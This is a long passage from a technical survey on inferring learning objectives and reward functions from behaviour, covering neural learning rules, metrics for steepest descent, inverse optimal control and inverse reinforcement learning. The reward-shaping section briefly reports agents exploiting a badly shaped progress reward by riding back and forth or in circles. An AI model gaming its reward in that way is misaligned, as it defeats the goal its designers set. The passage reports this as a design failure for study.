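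They first whitened natural images, which removes the correlations between pixels and equalises the variance in every direction. They then tried ten choices of f on these images. Seven produced oriented edge detectors, including f(u) = u³ and f(u) = −sin(u). Reversing the sign of any of these seven produced random-looking weights. A straight line, f(u) = u, learned nothing selective because it maximises variance, which whitening had equalised. The remaining two functions were symmetric around zero and produced localised fields with no preferred orientation.

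The reason is that an edge-shaped filter has a response near zero to most patches of natural images and a very large response to a few. Its responses therefore have a long-tailed distribution, somewhat like a Laplace distribution, while a random filter's responses are closer to a bell curve. If f(u) = u³, then F(u) = u⁴/4. For responses with a variance of 1, the average of F is 0.75 for a bell curve and 1.5 for a Laplace distribution, so the rule moves the filter towards edges. With f(u) = −u³, both averages change sign and the rule moves the filter away from edges. Since reversing the sign of f generally reverses the preference, Brito and Gerstner suggest that about half of all possible functions are suitable for learning such features.

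If we considered all these functions equally plausible, finding edge detectors would give us about one bit of information about f. It would confirm that the circuit is sensitive to long tails and rule out principal components, but most of the structure in the receptive fields comes from the images.

Finer measurements show differences between learned receptive fields and those of simple cells. Olshausen and Field's edge detectors responded to a band of spatial frequencies averaging 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2 times. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites a study by Ringach that found important differences between the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques and those that independent component analysis predicts. These differences are not enough to reject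 an objective. In Brito and Gerstner's simulations, the shapes of the receptive fields changed substantially when the network grew from 50 neurons to 1,000, and even more when the whitening was incomplete. These effects could outweigh those of changing f. A mismatch therefore counts against a combination of objective, network size and preprocessing, any of which could be wrong.

### Predicting brain activity with trained networks

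Neuroscientists now use the same strategy with much larger networks. They train a network on a task, show it and a person the same pictures, and test how well the network's internal activity predicts the person's brain activity. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* compares 72 networks as predictors of activity in 16 regions of the human visual system, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Even stark differences in architecture had little effect on the predictions. The training task had a clear effect, and networks trained to categorise images or learn from unlabelled ones did relatively well.

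The objective can therefore be detected to some extent in this kind of data, although the comparison leaves at least two quite different kinds of objective possible. A more targeted comparison can distinguish between specific candidates in specific parts of the brain. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* examines three networks: one fine-tuned towards a bias for animals, one fine-tuned towards a bias for objects, and one with only standard training on labelled photographs. In the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognise what they see, the way the brain grouped images correlated at 0.18 with the animal-biased network, 0.11 with the object-biased one and 0.08 with the standard one. The animal-biased network had no such advantage in the back part of the same region. These results rank three candidates for one part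 of the brain, but an untested candidate might match it better than all of them.

A more basic problem with treating good predictions as evidence of a shared objective is that a network can predict the brain well without sharing any goal the brain might have. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to reproduce fMRI recordings, with no visual task. On new images, they rivalled the best task-trained networks at predicting activity in areas selective for faces, bodies, words and scenes. Their objective is close to the vacuous one of behaving exactly as the system was observed to behave, although they did generalise.

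The fitting procedure also makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Researchers often reweight a network's features to fit the brain data before comparing the two, and this substantially improved the predictions in the comparison of 72 networks. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* aims to separate the effects of architecture, training task and fitting on a network's accuracy, and finds that diverse networks all predict high-level visual cortex well after training and fitting.

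An objective can also look right because a system meets it as a by-product of pursuing another. Bredenberg and Savin mention a theory that synapses change to keep a neuron's excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance. According to a later theory, this balance is only a consequence of learning to predict sensory input. Both theories fit a circuit whose inputs balance, so choosing between them requires finding conditions in which good prediction and balance do not occur together.

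### Watching the synapses change

A recording of a circuit as it learns contains more information than a snapshot of the circuit at rest. But Bredenberg and Savin show that even a perfect recording isn't enough to identify the loss if all we require of a loss is that learning reduces it.

A small change ΔW in the weights reduces L when the inner product ∇L · ΔW is negative, where ∇L is the gradient of L, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. If we replace L with σ(L), where σ is a differentiable function with a positive derivative, the chain rule gives the new gradient as σ′(L)∇L. Multiplying by the positive number σ′(L) doesn't change the sign of the inner product, so any small update that reduces L also reduces σ(L). Therefore σ(L), which shares L's minimum, remains a possible objective at every step towards that minimum.

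So can losses with different minima, at least for a while. Take the loss A = (w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)² from the earlier two-weight example and compare it with

D = (w1 − 1)² + (w2 + 1)²

D has its minimum at (1, −1). At the setting (0.5, 0.5), the negative gradient of A is (1, 1) and that of D is (1, −3). Suppose we see the circuit change in the direction (1, 0), which increases w1 and leaves w2 unchanged. The inner product of this update with either negative gradient is 1, so a small step in this direction reduces both losses. But the inner product of the two negative gradients is −2, so a small step along A's negative gradient would increase D.

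A small update reduces any loss whose negative gradient lies within 90 degrees of it. One update therefore rules out only half of the possible directions for the gradient, no matter how many weights there are. In this example the ambiguity lasts until w1 reaches 1. At (1, 0.5) the negative gradients are (0, 1) and (0, −3). These point in opposite directions, so no small update can reduce both losses.

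### Steepest according to which ruler?

Gradient descent on A would have moved the weights in the direction (1, 1), and gradient descent on D would have moved them in the direction (1, −3), but the circuit did neither. We could have ruled out both losses at the start for this reason only if we knew how to measure distance between settings.

Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, explain why that matters. The direction of steepest descent is the one that reduces the loss most for a small step of fixed length, so it depends on a metric, a rule for measuring the lengths of steps. They imagine a mountaineer who plans a route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared, the mountaineer will choose a different route up the same mountain. Hikers can use physical distance to decide which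 map is right, but there is no such standard for synaptic weights.

The problem arises even with a single parameter. Let the loss be (x − 1)², with x positive. If x moves down the gradient of the loss, then dx/dt = −2(x − 1). If a theorist instead describes the same system by √x, and √x moves down the gradient of the loss with respect to √x, then dx/dt = −8x(x − 1). Both equations lead to x = 1, but at x = 2, x changes eight times as fast under the second. With two or more parameters, a change of description can alter the direction as well as the speed.

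A metric can be written as a symmetric matrix M that gives any step s a squared length of sᵀMs, which is positive unless s is zero. Steepest descent then follows −M⁻¹∇L. For n parameters, M has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries, which is 3 for two parameters and 500,500 for a thousand. Each entry may vary with the values of the parameters.

Biology might supply some of these entries. A synapse's strength depends partly on how likely it is to release its chemical signal. Surace and colleagues suggest that raising this probability from 0.9 to 1.0 might use more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. A metric based on energy would then count the first change as larger. They note that the experimental data on such changes are consistent with the ordinary metric, which treats the two changes as equal, but are probably too few to rule out one based on energy.

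### Any rule that reduces a loss is steepest descent on it

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that any continuous learning rule that reduces a loss is steepest descent on that loss under some metric. So if the metric is completely unknown, the claim that a circuit follows the steepest path down a loss adds almost nothing to the claim that it reduces that loss.

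The proof is short. Let g be the update and y the negative gradient of L. If L is falling, then yᵀg, the inner product of y and g, is positive. We need a valid metric M with Mg = y, because multiplying both sides by M⁻¹ then gives g = M⁻¹y = −M⁻¹∇L, which is steepest descent. Choose vectors u₁, u₂ and so on that span all the directions at right angles to g, and let

M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + …

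Multiplying M by g removes every term containing a u, because each u is at right angles to g. This leaves y(yᵀg)/(yᵀg), which equals y.

M must also give every nonzero step s a positive squared length. That squared length is (yᵀs)²/(yᵀg) plus the sum of the squares of the inner products of s with the u vectors. None of these terms is negative, and they are all zero only if s is perpendicular to y and to every u. Any s perpendicular to every u is a multiple of g, and no nonzero multiple of g is perpendicular to y, because yᵀg is positive. M is therefore a valid metric. Conversely, steepest descent under any valid metric reduces the loss, because yᵀM⁻¹y is positive whenever y is not zero.

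In the example, g = (1, 0), and we can use the single vector u₁ = (0, 1). This gives a metric with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) for A, and one with rows (1, −3) and (−3, 10) for D. Multiplying each matrix by g gives the negative gradient of its objective, so the same update is steepest descent on A under the first metric and on D under the second.

We might still prefer A because its metric is less distorted. Shoji and colleagues measure distortion by the ratio of the metric's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which is 1 for the ordinary metric. They calculate that the smallest possible ratio is (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|), where ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient. This is about 5.8 for A and 38 for D. The comparison is useful if we have reason to think the ordinary metric is nearly right. Otherwise the scale of the axes is arbitrary, and stretching them changes both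 ratios.

The theorem also extends to learning in separate steps, if the steps are small enough. The loss can rise temporarily as long as it falls over a longer window, because the average loss over that window then falls steadily. One of Shoji and colleagues' examples is feedback alignment, which trains a network by sending errors backwards through fixed random connections. Ordinary backpropagation needs backward connections that match the forward ones, and Bredenberg and Savin report no evidence that the brain has these. Feedback alignment isn't gradient descent in the usual sense, but Shoji and colleagues found metrics under which its updates are steepest descent when it trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits.

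They conclude that the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes. If every rule that reduces a loss counts as steepest descent on it, one could also conclude that calling a rule steepest descent tells us only that the loss falls.

### What the path can rule out

If the metric M were known, each update g would give the gradient of L at that setting, since ∇L = −Mg. Updates from across a region would then determine L there, up to an additive constant.

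An observer could then distinguish even A from A², which rank every setting alike. The gradient of A² is 2A times the gradient of A, so descent on A² is four times as fast as descent on A at (0, 0), where A = 2, and equally fast at (0.5, 0.5), where A = 0.5. But the observer would have to know that the learning rate was the same at both settings, because a rate that varies between settings amounts to a different metric.

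Surace and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow the choice of metric before looking at the data. A theorist might treat equal percentage changes as equal distances, or require the metric to treat all neurons of the same type alike. For parameters that describe probability distributions, the standard choice in statistics is the Fisher information metric. It has special mathematical properties, but Surace and colleagues see no clear reason why natural selection would have favoured it.

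When the metric is unknown, the path still provides some information. If learning always reduces a fixed loss, every setting on the path must have a lower loss than those before it. Suppose the circuit moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) and then to (1, 1). On the last stretch A falls from 0.25 to 0, but D rises from 2.25 to 4, so we can rule out D. Starting the circuit from many different settings would give more such comparisons, but they would never distinguish A from A², and we could not compare two settings unless some path led from one to the other.

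If the weights change and later return to where they started, no fixed loss can have fallen throughout, because it would have the same value at the start and the end. Weights that spiral inward can still reduce a fixed loss. If w1 changes at the rate −w1 − w2 and w2 at the rate w1 − w2, the weights circle the origin as they approach it, and w1² + w2² falls all the way. By Shoji and colleagues' theorem, this spiral is therefore steepest descent under a suitable metric.

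Parts of the circuit could each be reducing a loss even if the circuit as a whole cycles. Suppose one part controls w1 and descends the loss w1·w2, while another controls w2 and descends −w1·w2. Then w1 changes at the rate −w2 and w2 at the rate w1, so the point (w1, w2) circles forever. Bredenberg and Savin consider something like this a real possibility, since the brain may be a collection of systems whose goals only partly overlap. A loss that changes over time could also produce cycles. Bredenberg and Savin also point to Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory, in which learning is useful because it creates stable patterns of activity, not because it directly reduces an objective.

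### Telling learning rules apart

A learning rule is easier to identify than a loss if we have a short list of candidates. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested this in simulation, where they knew which rule had trained each network. They trained 1,056 artificial networks with four rules: two common forms of gradient descent, feedback alignment, and a related rule that also adjusts the backward connections. The networks spanned ten architectures and four tasks, three with images and one with speech.

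Nayebi and colleagues recorded summary statistics of each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights or activity, at 21 points during training. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The best classifier rarely confused any two rules, and did nearly as well on architectures it had not been trained on. The classifiers also easily separated two of the rules among networks that reached similar accuracy, so final performance doesn't explain their success.

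They also made the data more like what a neuroscientist could collect. Activity was more reliable than weights when measurements were noisy or covered only a small fraction of the network, and a few hundred neurons could be enough to tell learning rules apart. Measurements spread widely over learning were more useful than the same number taken close together. This fits an earlier finding by Kunin and colleagues that time-averaged activity from the visual cortex of adult macaques, recorded while the animals passively viewed images, was not enough to separate many classes of rule.

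These results are more informative about how a network learns than about what it is learning to do, because networks trained on the same task shared a loss, whichever of the four rules adjusted their weights. However, there was some sign that the loss matters to the dynamics. The classifier did worst when it generalised from networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, or from deep networks to shallow ones. Bredenberg and Savin cite the study as evidence that supervised and unsupervised objectives may be distinguishable by their effects on plasticity. The test would be harder in a brain, where the true rule might not be among the candidates and the classifier would still have to pick one of them.

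Learning rules can be easier to tell apart when the experimenter controls part of the system. In a brain-machine interface, a decoder turns the activity of recorded neurons into an output such as cursor movement, and the experimenter knows exactly how the decoder works. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) simulates this set-up to compare supervised learning, which sends the error back to the neurons through an internal model of the decoder, with reinforcement learning, which relies on a reward for good performance. The two rules predict different changes in the neurons' activity if the internal model differs enough from the real decoder. When it did, comparing these predictions with the change in activity between early and late trials correctly identified the rule in a simple linear network.

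Researchers studying real brains have often had to assume more. According to Nayebi and colleagues, Lim and colleagues inferred a Hebbian rule from the responses of macaque neurons to new and familiar pictures. They assumed a particular architecture and a single class of rule, and used the recordings to work out the details.

Finding out which signals control plasticity could narrow down the possible objectives as well as the possible rules. Bredenberg and Savin discuss REINFORCE, an algorithm in which each synapse changes according to its neurons' activity, multiplied by a single reward signal broadcast to the whole circuit. An experimenter could look for a chemical signal that acts this way, then stimulate or silence its source to see whether learning improves or stops. A positive result would exclude rules that use no feedback and rules that need more detailed feedback. In principle, REINFORCE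 can train a network on any objective. But some unsupervised objectives depend on the activity of every neuron in the circuit, and Bredenberg and Savin know of no evidence that the brain computes and broadcasts such quantities. They therefore consider an explicit reward much more plausible.

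## An optimal agent in a known environment: which rewards fit its behaviour

A theorist who studies a brain circuit has to guess both how the circuit learns and what the learning achieves. The problem is simpler if we know an agent's environment exactly and know that the agent acts optimally in it, because then only the objective is unknown.

Control engineers worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a feedback rule is optimal for some cost. In the simplest case, a controller steers a single quantity x, such as a ship's distance from its course, by choosing the rate u at which x changes. The cost is qx² + ru², added up over time, so q is the price of being off course and r is the price of steering hard. If the controller follows the rule u = −kx, the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), and a starting error of x₀ leads to a total cost of

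½x₀²(q/k + rk)

This is lowest when the gain k is the square root of q/r. An observer who sees a gain of 2 therefore learns that q/r = 4, but can't tell whether q and r are 4 and 1 or 40 and 10.

That seems close to full identification, but it assumes that the cost is quadratic. The cost (1 + x²)(4x² + u²), which penalises large errors more heavily, also makes u = −2x optimal. We can check this by adding the rate at which 2x² + x⁴ changes, which is (4x + 4x³)u. The sum is (1 + x²)(u + 2x)², which is zero when u = −2x and positive otherwise. The added term integrates to −(2x₀² + x₀⁴) along every path from x₀ to zero, so it doesn't affect which path has the lowest total cost.

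### Markov decision processes

AI researchers usually study the problem in a Markov decision process, a model of an environment with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

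A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of rewards from that state onwards, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. These highest values are the only solution of Bellman's equation,

V(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states s′. An action is optimal if it attains the maximum.

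Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what may be its largest application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which captured how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. Route recommendations based on this function were 16 to 24 per cent better on a measure of overall quality.

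### Ng and Russell's inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. They assumed the reward depends only on the current state, so we can write it as a list R with one number per state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the actions the agent takes, and let V be the list of state values under its policy. The value of a state is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ, so V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

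Now suppose that the agent departs from its policy for one step by taking some other action a, and then returns to it. The departure doesn't change the current reward, which depends only on the state. It changes only where the agent goes next. So a single departure never helps if P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state and for every other action a. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

If no single departure helps, no series of departures does either. We can undo the departures in a finite series one at a time, starting with the last, without lowering the total. In an endless series, the departures after step n can change the total by at most an amount proportional to γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The inequalities are therefore both necessary and sufficient for optimality. The university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) derives the same condition directly from Bellman's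 equation.

Consider an environment with two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Being in state 1 earns r1 per step and being in state 2 earns r2. We see an agent that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. In both states its chosen action leads to state 2 and the alternative leads to state 1, so its policy is optimal if V2 ≥ V1. The agent spends every later step in state 2 wherever it starts, so the two values differ only in the first reward:

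V2 − V1 = r2 − r1

The behaviour therefore fits every reward with r2 at least as large as r1. These rewards fill half of the plane with axes r1 and r2. They include (0, 1), (0, 1000) and (−5, −4). They also include (0, 0), under which every policy is optimal because the agent gets the same reward whatever it does.

### Why the set keeps all its dimensions

An inequality removes everything on one side of a line and leaves a two-dimensional region, whereas an equation such as r2 = r1 + 1 would have left only a line. More generally, if a reward satisfies all the inequalities strictly, so does every reward close enough to it, whichever of its numbers we change. With 1,000 states there are 1,000 unknown numbers, and an observer could know the agent's action in every state without being able to determine any of them.

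Ties are the exception. Suppose the agent moves on every step, swapping between the two states forever. Its action in state 1 requires V2 ≥ V1 and its action in state 2 requires V1 ≥ V2, so the two values must be equal, which happens only if r1 = r2. The compatible rewards then form a line, and under all of them the agent has no reason to prefer swapping to anything else. An observer might reasonably suspect that the agent earns something for moving, but a reward that depends only on the state can't express that. Rawat and Rust point out that a single action is generally best in each state, so ties are rare for optimal agents.

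*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) geometrically describes the set of rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. Under any policy, the agent spends some discounted share of its time on each combination of state and action, and its total reward is the sum of these shares weighted by the rewards. The achievable shares form a region with flat sides. If the agent has a single best policy, that policy therefore lies at a corner of the region, and the rewards that fit its behaviour form a cone that longer observation doesn't shrink.

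Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward, although they show that agents that choose partly at random can reveal more about it.

### Potential shaping

Some rewards in the compatible set seem to describe quite different motives. Engineers discovered one way to construct such rewards while trying to make agents learn faster. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so designers often reward progress as well.

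Adding a reward can change which behaviour is optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that must travel through a row of positions to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designers add 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 while a step back still earns −1. Going back and forth then earns 1 every two steps, and the agent can do this for ever. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

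Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. A safe addition starts with a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, this means that a step back must lose the same 3 that a step forward gains.

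To prove that the addition never changes which policies are optimal, follow the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added rewards, with their discounts, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −Φ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with the next, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every path from s₀ by exactly −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every policy that starts at s₀, so the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, stays the same.

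Take the two-state environment with a discount rate of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step that ends in state 2. Let the potential be 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Stay in state 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The two rewards seem to express different preferences. The original rewards being in state 2, while the new one rewards arriving there, penalizes leaving, and gives nothing for staying. Yet the optimal policy under both is to go to state 2 and stay. Starting from state 1, this policy earns a total discounted reward of 10 in either case. A policy that swaps states on every step also earns the same total under both, about 5.26, which is the sum of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … under the original reward and 10 − 9 + 8.1 − … under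 the new one.

A potential of 10 in both states subtracts 1 from every reward, so the agent gets 0 for every step that ends in state 2 and −1 for any other step. This reward amounts to a list of the right actions with a penalty for all others, much like the vacuous objective of behaving exactly as observed. More generally, Klassen notes that using the optimal values as the potential makes the new optimal value zero in every state.

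Kalman's controller has the same ambiguity. Adding 2xu to the cost 4x² + u² changes the total by −x₀² on every path that brings x to zero, because 2xu is the rate at which x² changes. The optimal gain is therefore still 2, although the new cost equals 3x² + (x + u)², whose second term is smallest at a gain of 1.

### All the rewards with the same optimal actions

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes to a reward that never make a suboptimal policy optimal in any environment. But an observer who has seen an agent in only one environment must also consider rewards that fit its behaviour there and would make different behaviour optimal elsewhere.

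Each possible body of data has its own compatible set, and Skalse and colleagues call the resulting division of all rewards into groups the invariance partition of the data source. If the data are an optimal agent's policy in a known environment, the groups have an exact description. R₂ is in the same group as R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

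with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Skalse and colleagues call such a change from R₁ to R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation.

The proof uses Bellman's equation. Every state has at least one optimal action under R₁, so Ψ(s) is the largest value that the left-hand side takes in that state. Ψ therefore solves Bellman's equation for R₂, and because the solution is unique, Ψ gives the optimal values under R₂. The actions with equality are then the optimal actions under R₂, and by assumption also those under R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, we can take Ψ to be the optimal values under R₂.

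This lets us construct every compatible reward. In the two-state environment, we choose any two numbers Ψ1 and Ψ2, then set the rewards for the four kinds of step. The table shows the original reward, the shaped one and a stranger one.

| Step | Requirement | Ψ = (10, 10) | Ψ = (10, 0) | Ψ = (−50, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move from 1 to 2 | equal to Ψ1 − 0.9Ψ2 | 1 | 10 | −68 |
| Stay in state 2 | equal to 0.1Ψ2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
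| Stay in state 1 | below 0.1Ψ1 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | below Ψ2 − 0.9Ψ1 | 0 | −10 | 60 |

The last reward function gives the agent −68 for entering state 2 and 60 for leaving it, but the agent should still go to state 2 and stay there. Staying in state 1 gives −6 per step, for a discounted total of −60. Entering state 2 gives −68 and then 2 per step, for a discounted total of −50. Once the agent is in state 2, leaving would give it 60 but return it to state 1, which is worth −50. After discounting, leaving is therefore worth 15, while staying is worth 20.

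*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar recipe for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Each compatible reward is the sum of a shaping term and a penalty for actions the agent doesn't take. With n states and k actions, there are nk expected rewards to find if rewards may depend on the action. If one action is optimal in each state, we can choose n values freely and n(k − 1) penalties of any positive size. That makes nk choices in total, so the compatible set again has as many dimensions as the space of rewards.

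If the environment is partly random, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour, because the rewards for individual outcomes can change as long as each action's average reward stays the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 for one state and 0 for the other gives the same average as a reward of 5 for either.

The theorem needs the assumption that the agent breaks ties by taking every optimal action at least some of the time. An observer can then infer that any action the agent never takes is suboptimal. In the two-state example, this excludes the all-zero reward and leaves only rewards with r2 strictly greater than r1. Without the assumption, the all-zero reward would fit both an agent that always goes to state 2 and one that always goes to state 1, so rewards would no longer sort into separate groups.

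Observers also rarely see a complete policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that recordings of real traffic contain the paths that cars took, but not what their drivers would have done in every contingency. Suppose our agent starts in state 2 and never leaves. With a reward of 1 for each step that ends in state 2 and 0 for any other step, it would go back to state 2 if we put it in state 1. If staying in state 1 earned 1.05 instead of 0, it would remain there, but its behaviour in state 2 would be the same. We can still rule out rewards above about 1.11 for staying in state 1, because the agent would then do better to leave state 2 and we would see it leave.

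### When the ambiguity matters

As before, the ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards in a group give the same answer for the intended use. If that use is finding an optimal policy for the same environment, any reward in the last table will work, although the four numbers have almost nothing in common.

Rewards that share an optimal policy can still rank other policies differently. Suppose two agents start in state 1, and the first stays there while the second switches states on every step. Under both the original reward and the shaped one, the first agent earns 0 and the second about 5.26. Under the reward that gives −68 for entering state 2, the first earns −60 and the second about −74, so their order is reversed. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, because training algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best one. Shaping preserves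 this order, but not every transformation that preserves optimal policies does.

The same test can show that a data source is inadequate even for finding the best policy. Suppose an observer learns which of any two stretches of behaviour earns more, but not how much more. Several relabellings of the reward may fit this information, and they can rank gambles differently, as in the earlier coin tosses. An optimal agent's choice between two gambles would then reveal more about the right policy than a complete ranking of the outcomes.

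The size of the compatible set is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know the agent's motives. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this aim from imitation, which doesn't require the inferred preferences to be the real ones, provided they help the copy perform well. We can't even tell whether our agent cares a little or a great deal about state 2, since (0, 1) and (0, 1000) fit its behaviour equally well. An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also become harmful when the environment changes.

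### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. One version, an early maximum-margin method, adds up what the agent would lose in each state by departing from its policy for a single step, and chooses the reward that makes this total largest. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 would multiply the losses by 1,000, so the method also needs a limit on the size of the rewards. Slides from a 2024 Brown University course mention this limit and an optional penalty on large rewards that favours solutions with many zeros.

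In the two-state example, the agent loses 0.9(r2 − r1) from a single departure in either state, so the method maximises the total, 1.8(r2 − r1). It returns (−1, 1) if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and (0, 1) if they must lie between 0 and 1. With the wider limits and an added penalty of λ(|r1| + |r2|), the answer stays at (−1, 1) while λ is below 1.8 and jumps to (0, 0) when λ is above it. The agent's behaviour is the same in all of these cases. If its true reward were (0.4, 0.5), the method would return the same answers.

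Other ways of choosing give other answers. The Indian Institute of Science lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that different studies impose different secondary objectives to obtain a unique reward. If we require r1 and r2 to be non-negative and add up to 1, r2 can still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. A maximum-margin method chooses r2 = 1. Lazzati and Metelli have studied a method that chooses the centre of the compatible set, which here is 0.75. Each method gives a unique result only because of its rule for choosing, and would give the same result whichever reward in the range was the true one.

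A learner can use a chosen reward to perform about as well as an expert, even if it never recovers the expert's own reward. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include collisions and time spent in the right-hand lane. Suppose there are two features, each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the learner's discounted totals differ from the expert's by 0.1 for one feature and 0.05 for the other. Their total rewards then differ by at most 0.15, whatever the weights are. The guarantee depends on having listed every feature the expert cares about.

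Narrowing the set itself takes further evidence. Kim and colleagues use several imperfect agents, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of optimal performance. In a simplified version of their method, suppose that a second agent with the same reward starts in state 1 and never leaves, and that we know it falls short by at most 0.45 per step on a discounted average. An optimal agent that starts in state 1 averages 0.1r1 + 0.9r2, while the second agent averages r1. The shortfall is 0.9(r2 − r1), so r2 exceeds r1 by at most 0.5. If the two still add up to 1, the upper limit on r2 drops from 1 to 0.75, while the lower limit stays at 0.5. The uninformative reward of 0.5 in both states therefore still fits, and the new upper limit depends entirely on the figure of 0.45, which can't be worked out from the two agents' behaviour alone.

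## An agent with random choices, seen in one environment or several

An optimal agent takes its best action whether the alternative is slightly worse or disastrous, so we can't tell from its choices how much worse the alternative is. We can learn more from an agent that sometimes errs, as long as it makes serious errors less often than minor ones. Suppose it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value and λ is a positive number called the temperature. If it picks the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1, so the better action is worth about λ more. At 90 per cent, the difference is about 2.2λ.

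The observer has to know the temperature λ to use this. Doubling both an agent's rewards and its temperature leaves the frequencies of its choices unchanged, so behaviour determines the rewards only in units of λ.

Researchers use two versions of this model. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as though all its later choices will be optimal. An entropy-regularised agent takes its later randomness into account and gets a bonus for it. It maximises the expected discounted total of f(s, a) − λ log π(a|s), where f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent does so. The average of the second term is λ times the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how evenly they are spread.

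### The rewards that fit one noisy agent

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found all the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised agent's policy. Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s onwards, including the bonus. Action a is then worth Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], and the agent picks the probabilities that maximise the average of Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, which requires Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s) to be the same for every action. This common value is also the average, so it equals V(s). Rearranging gives

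f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

We can learn π and the transition probabilities by observing the agent for long enough, but not V. Any function v of the state can replace V in the formula for f. With f defined this way, f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − λ log π(a|s) equals v(s) for every action, which is the condition for π to be the best policy and v its value. The equation for the values has only one solution, so an agent with this reward would behave exactly as observed.

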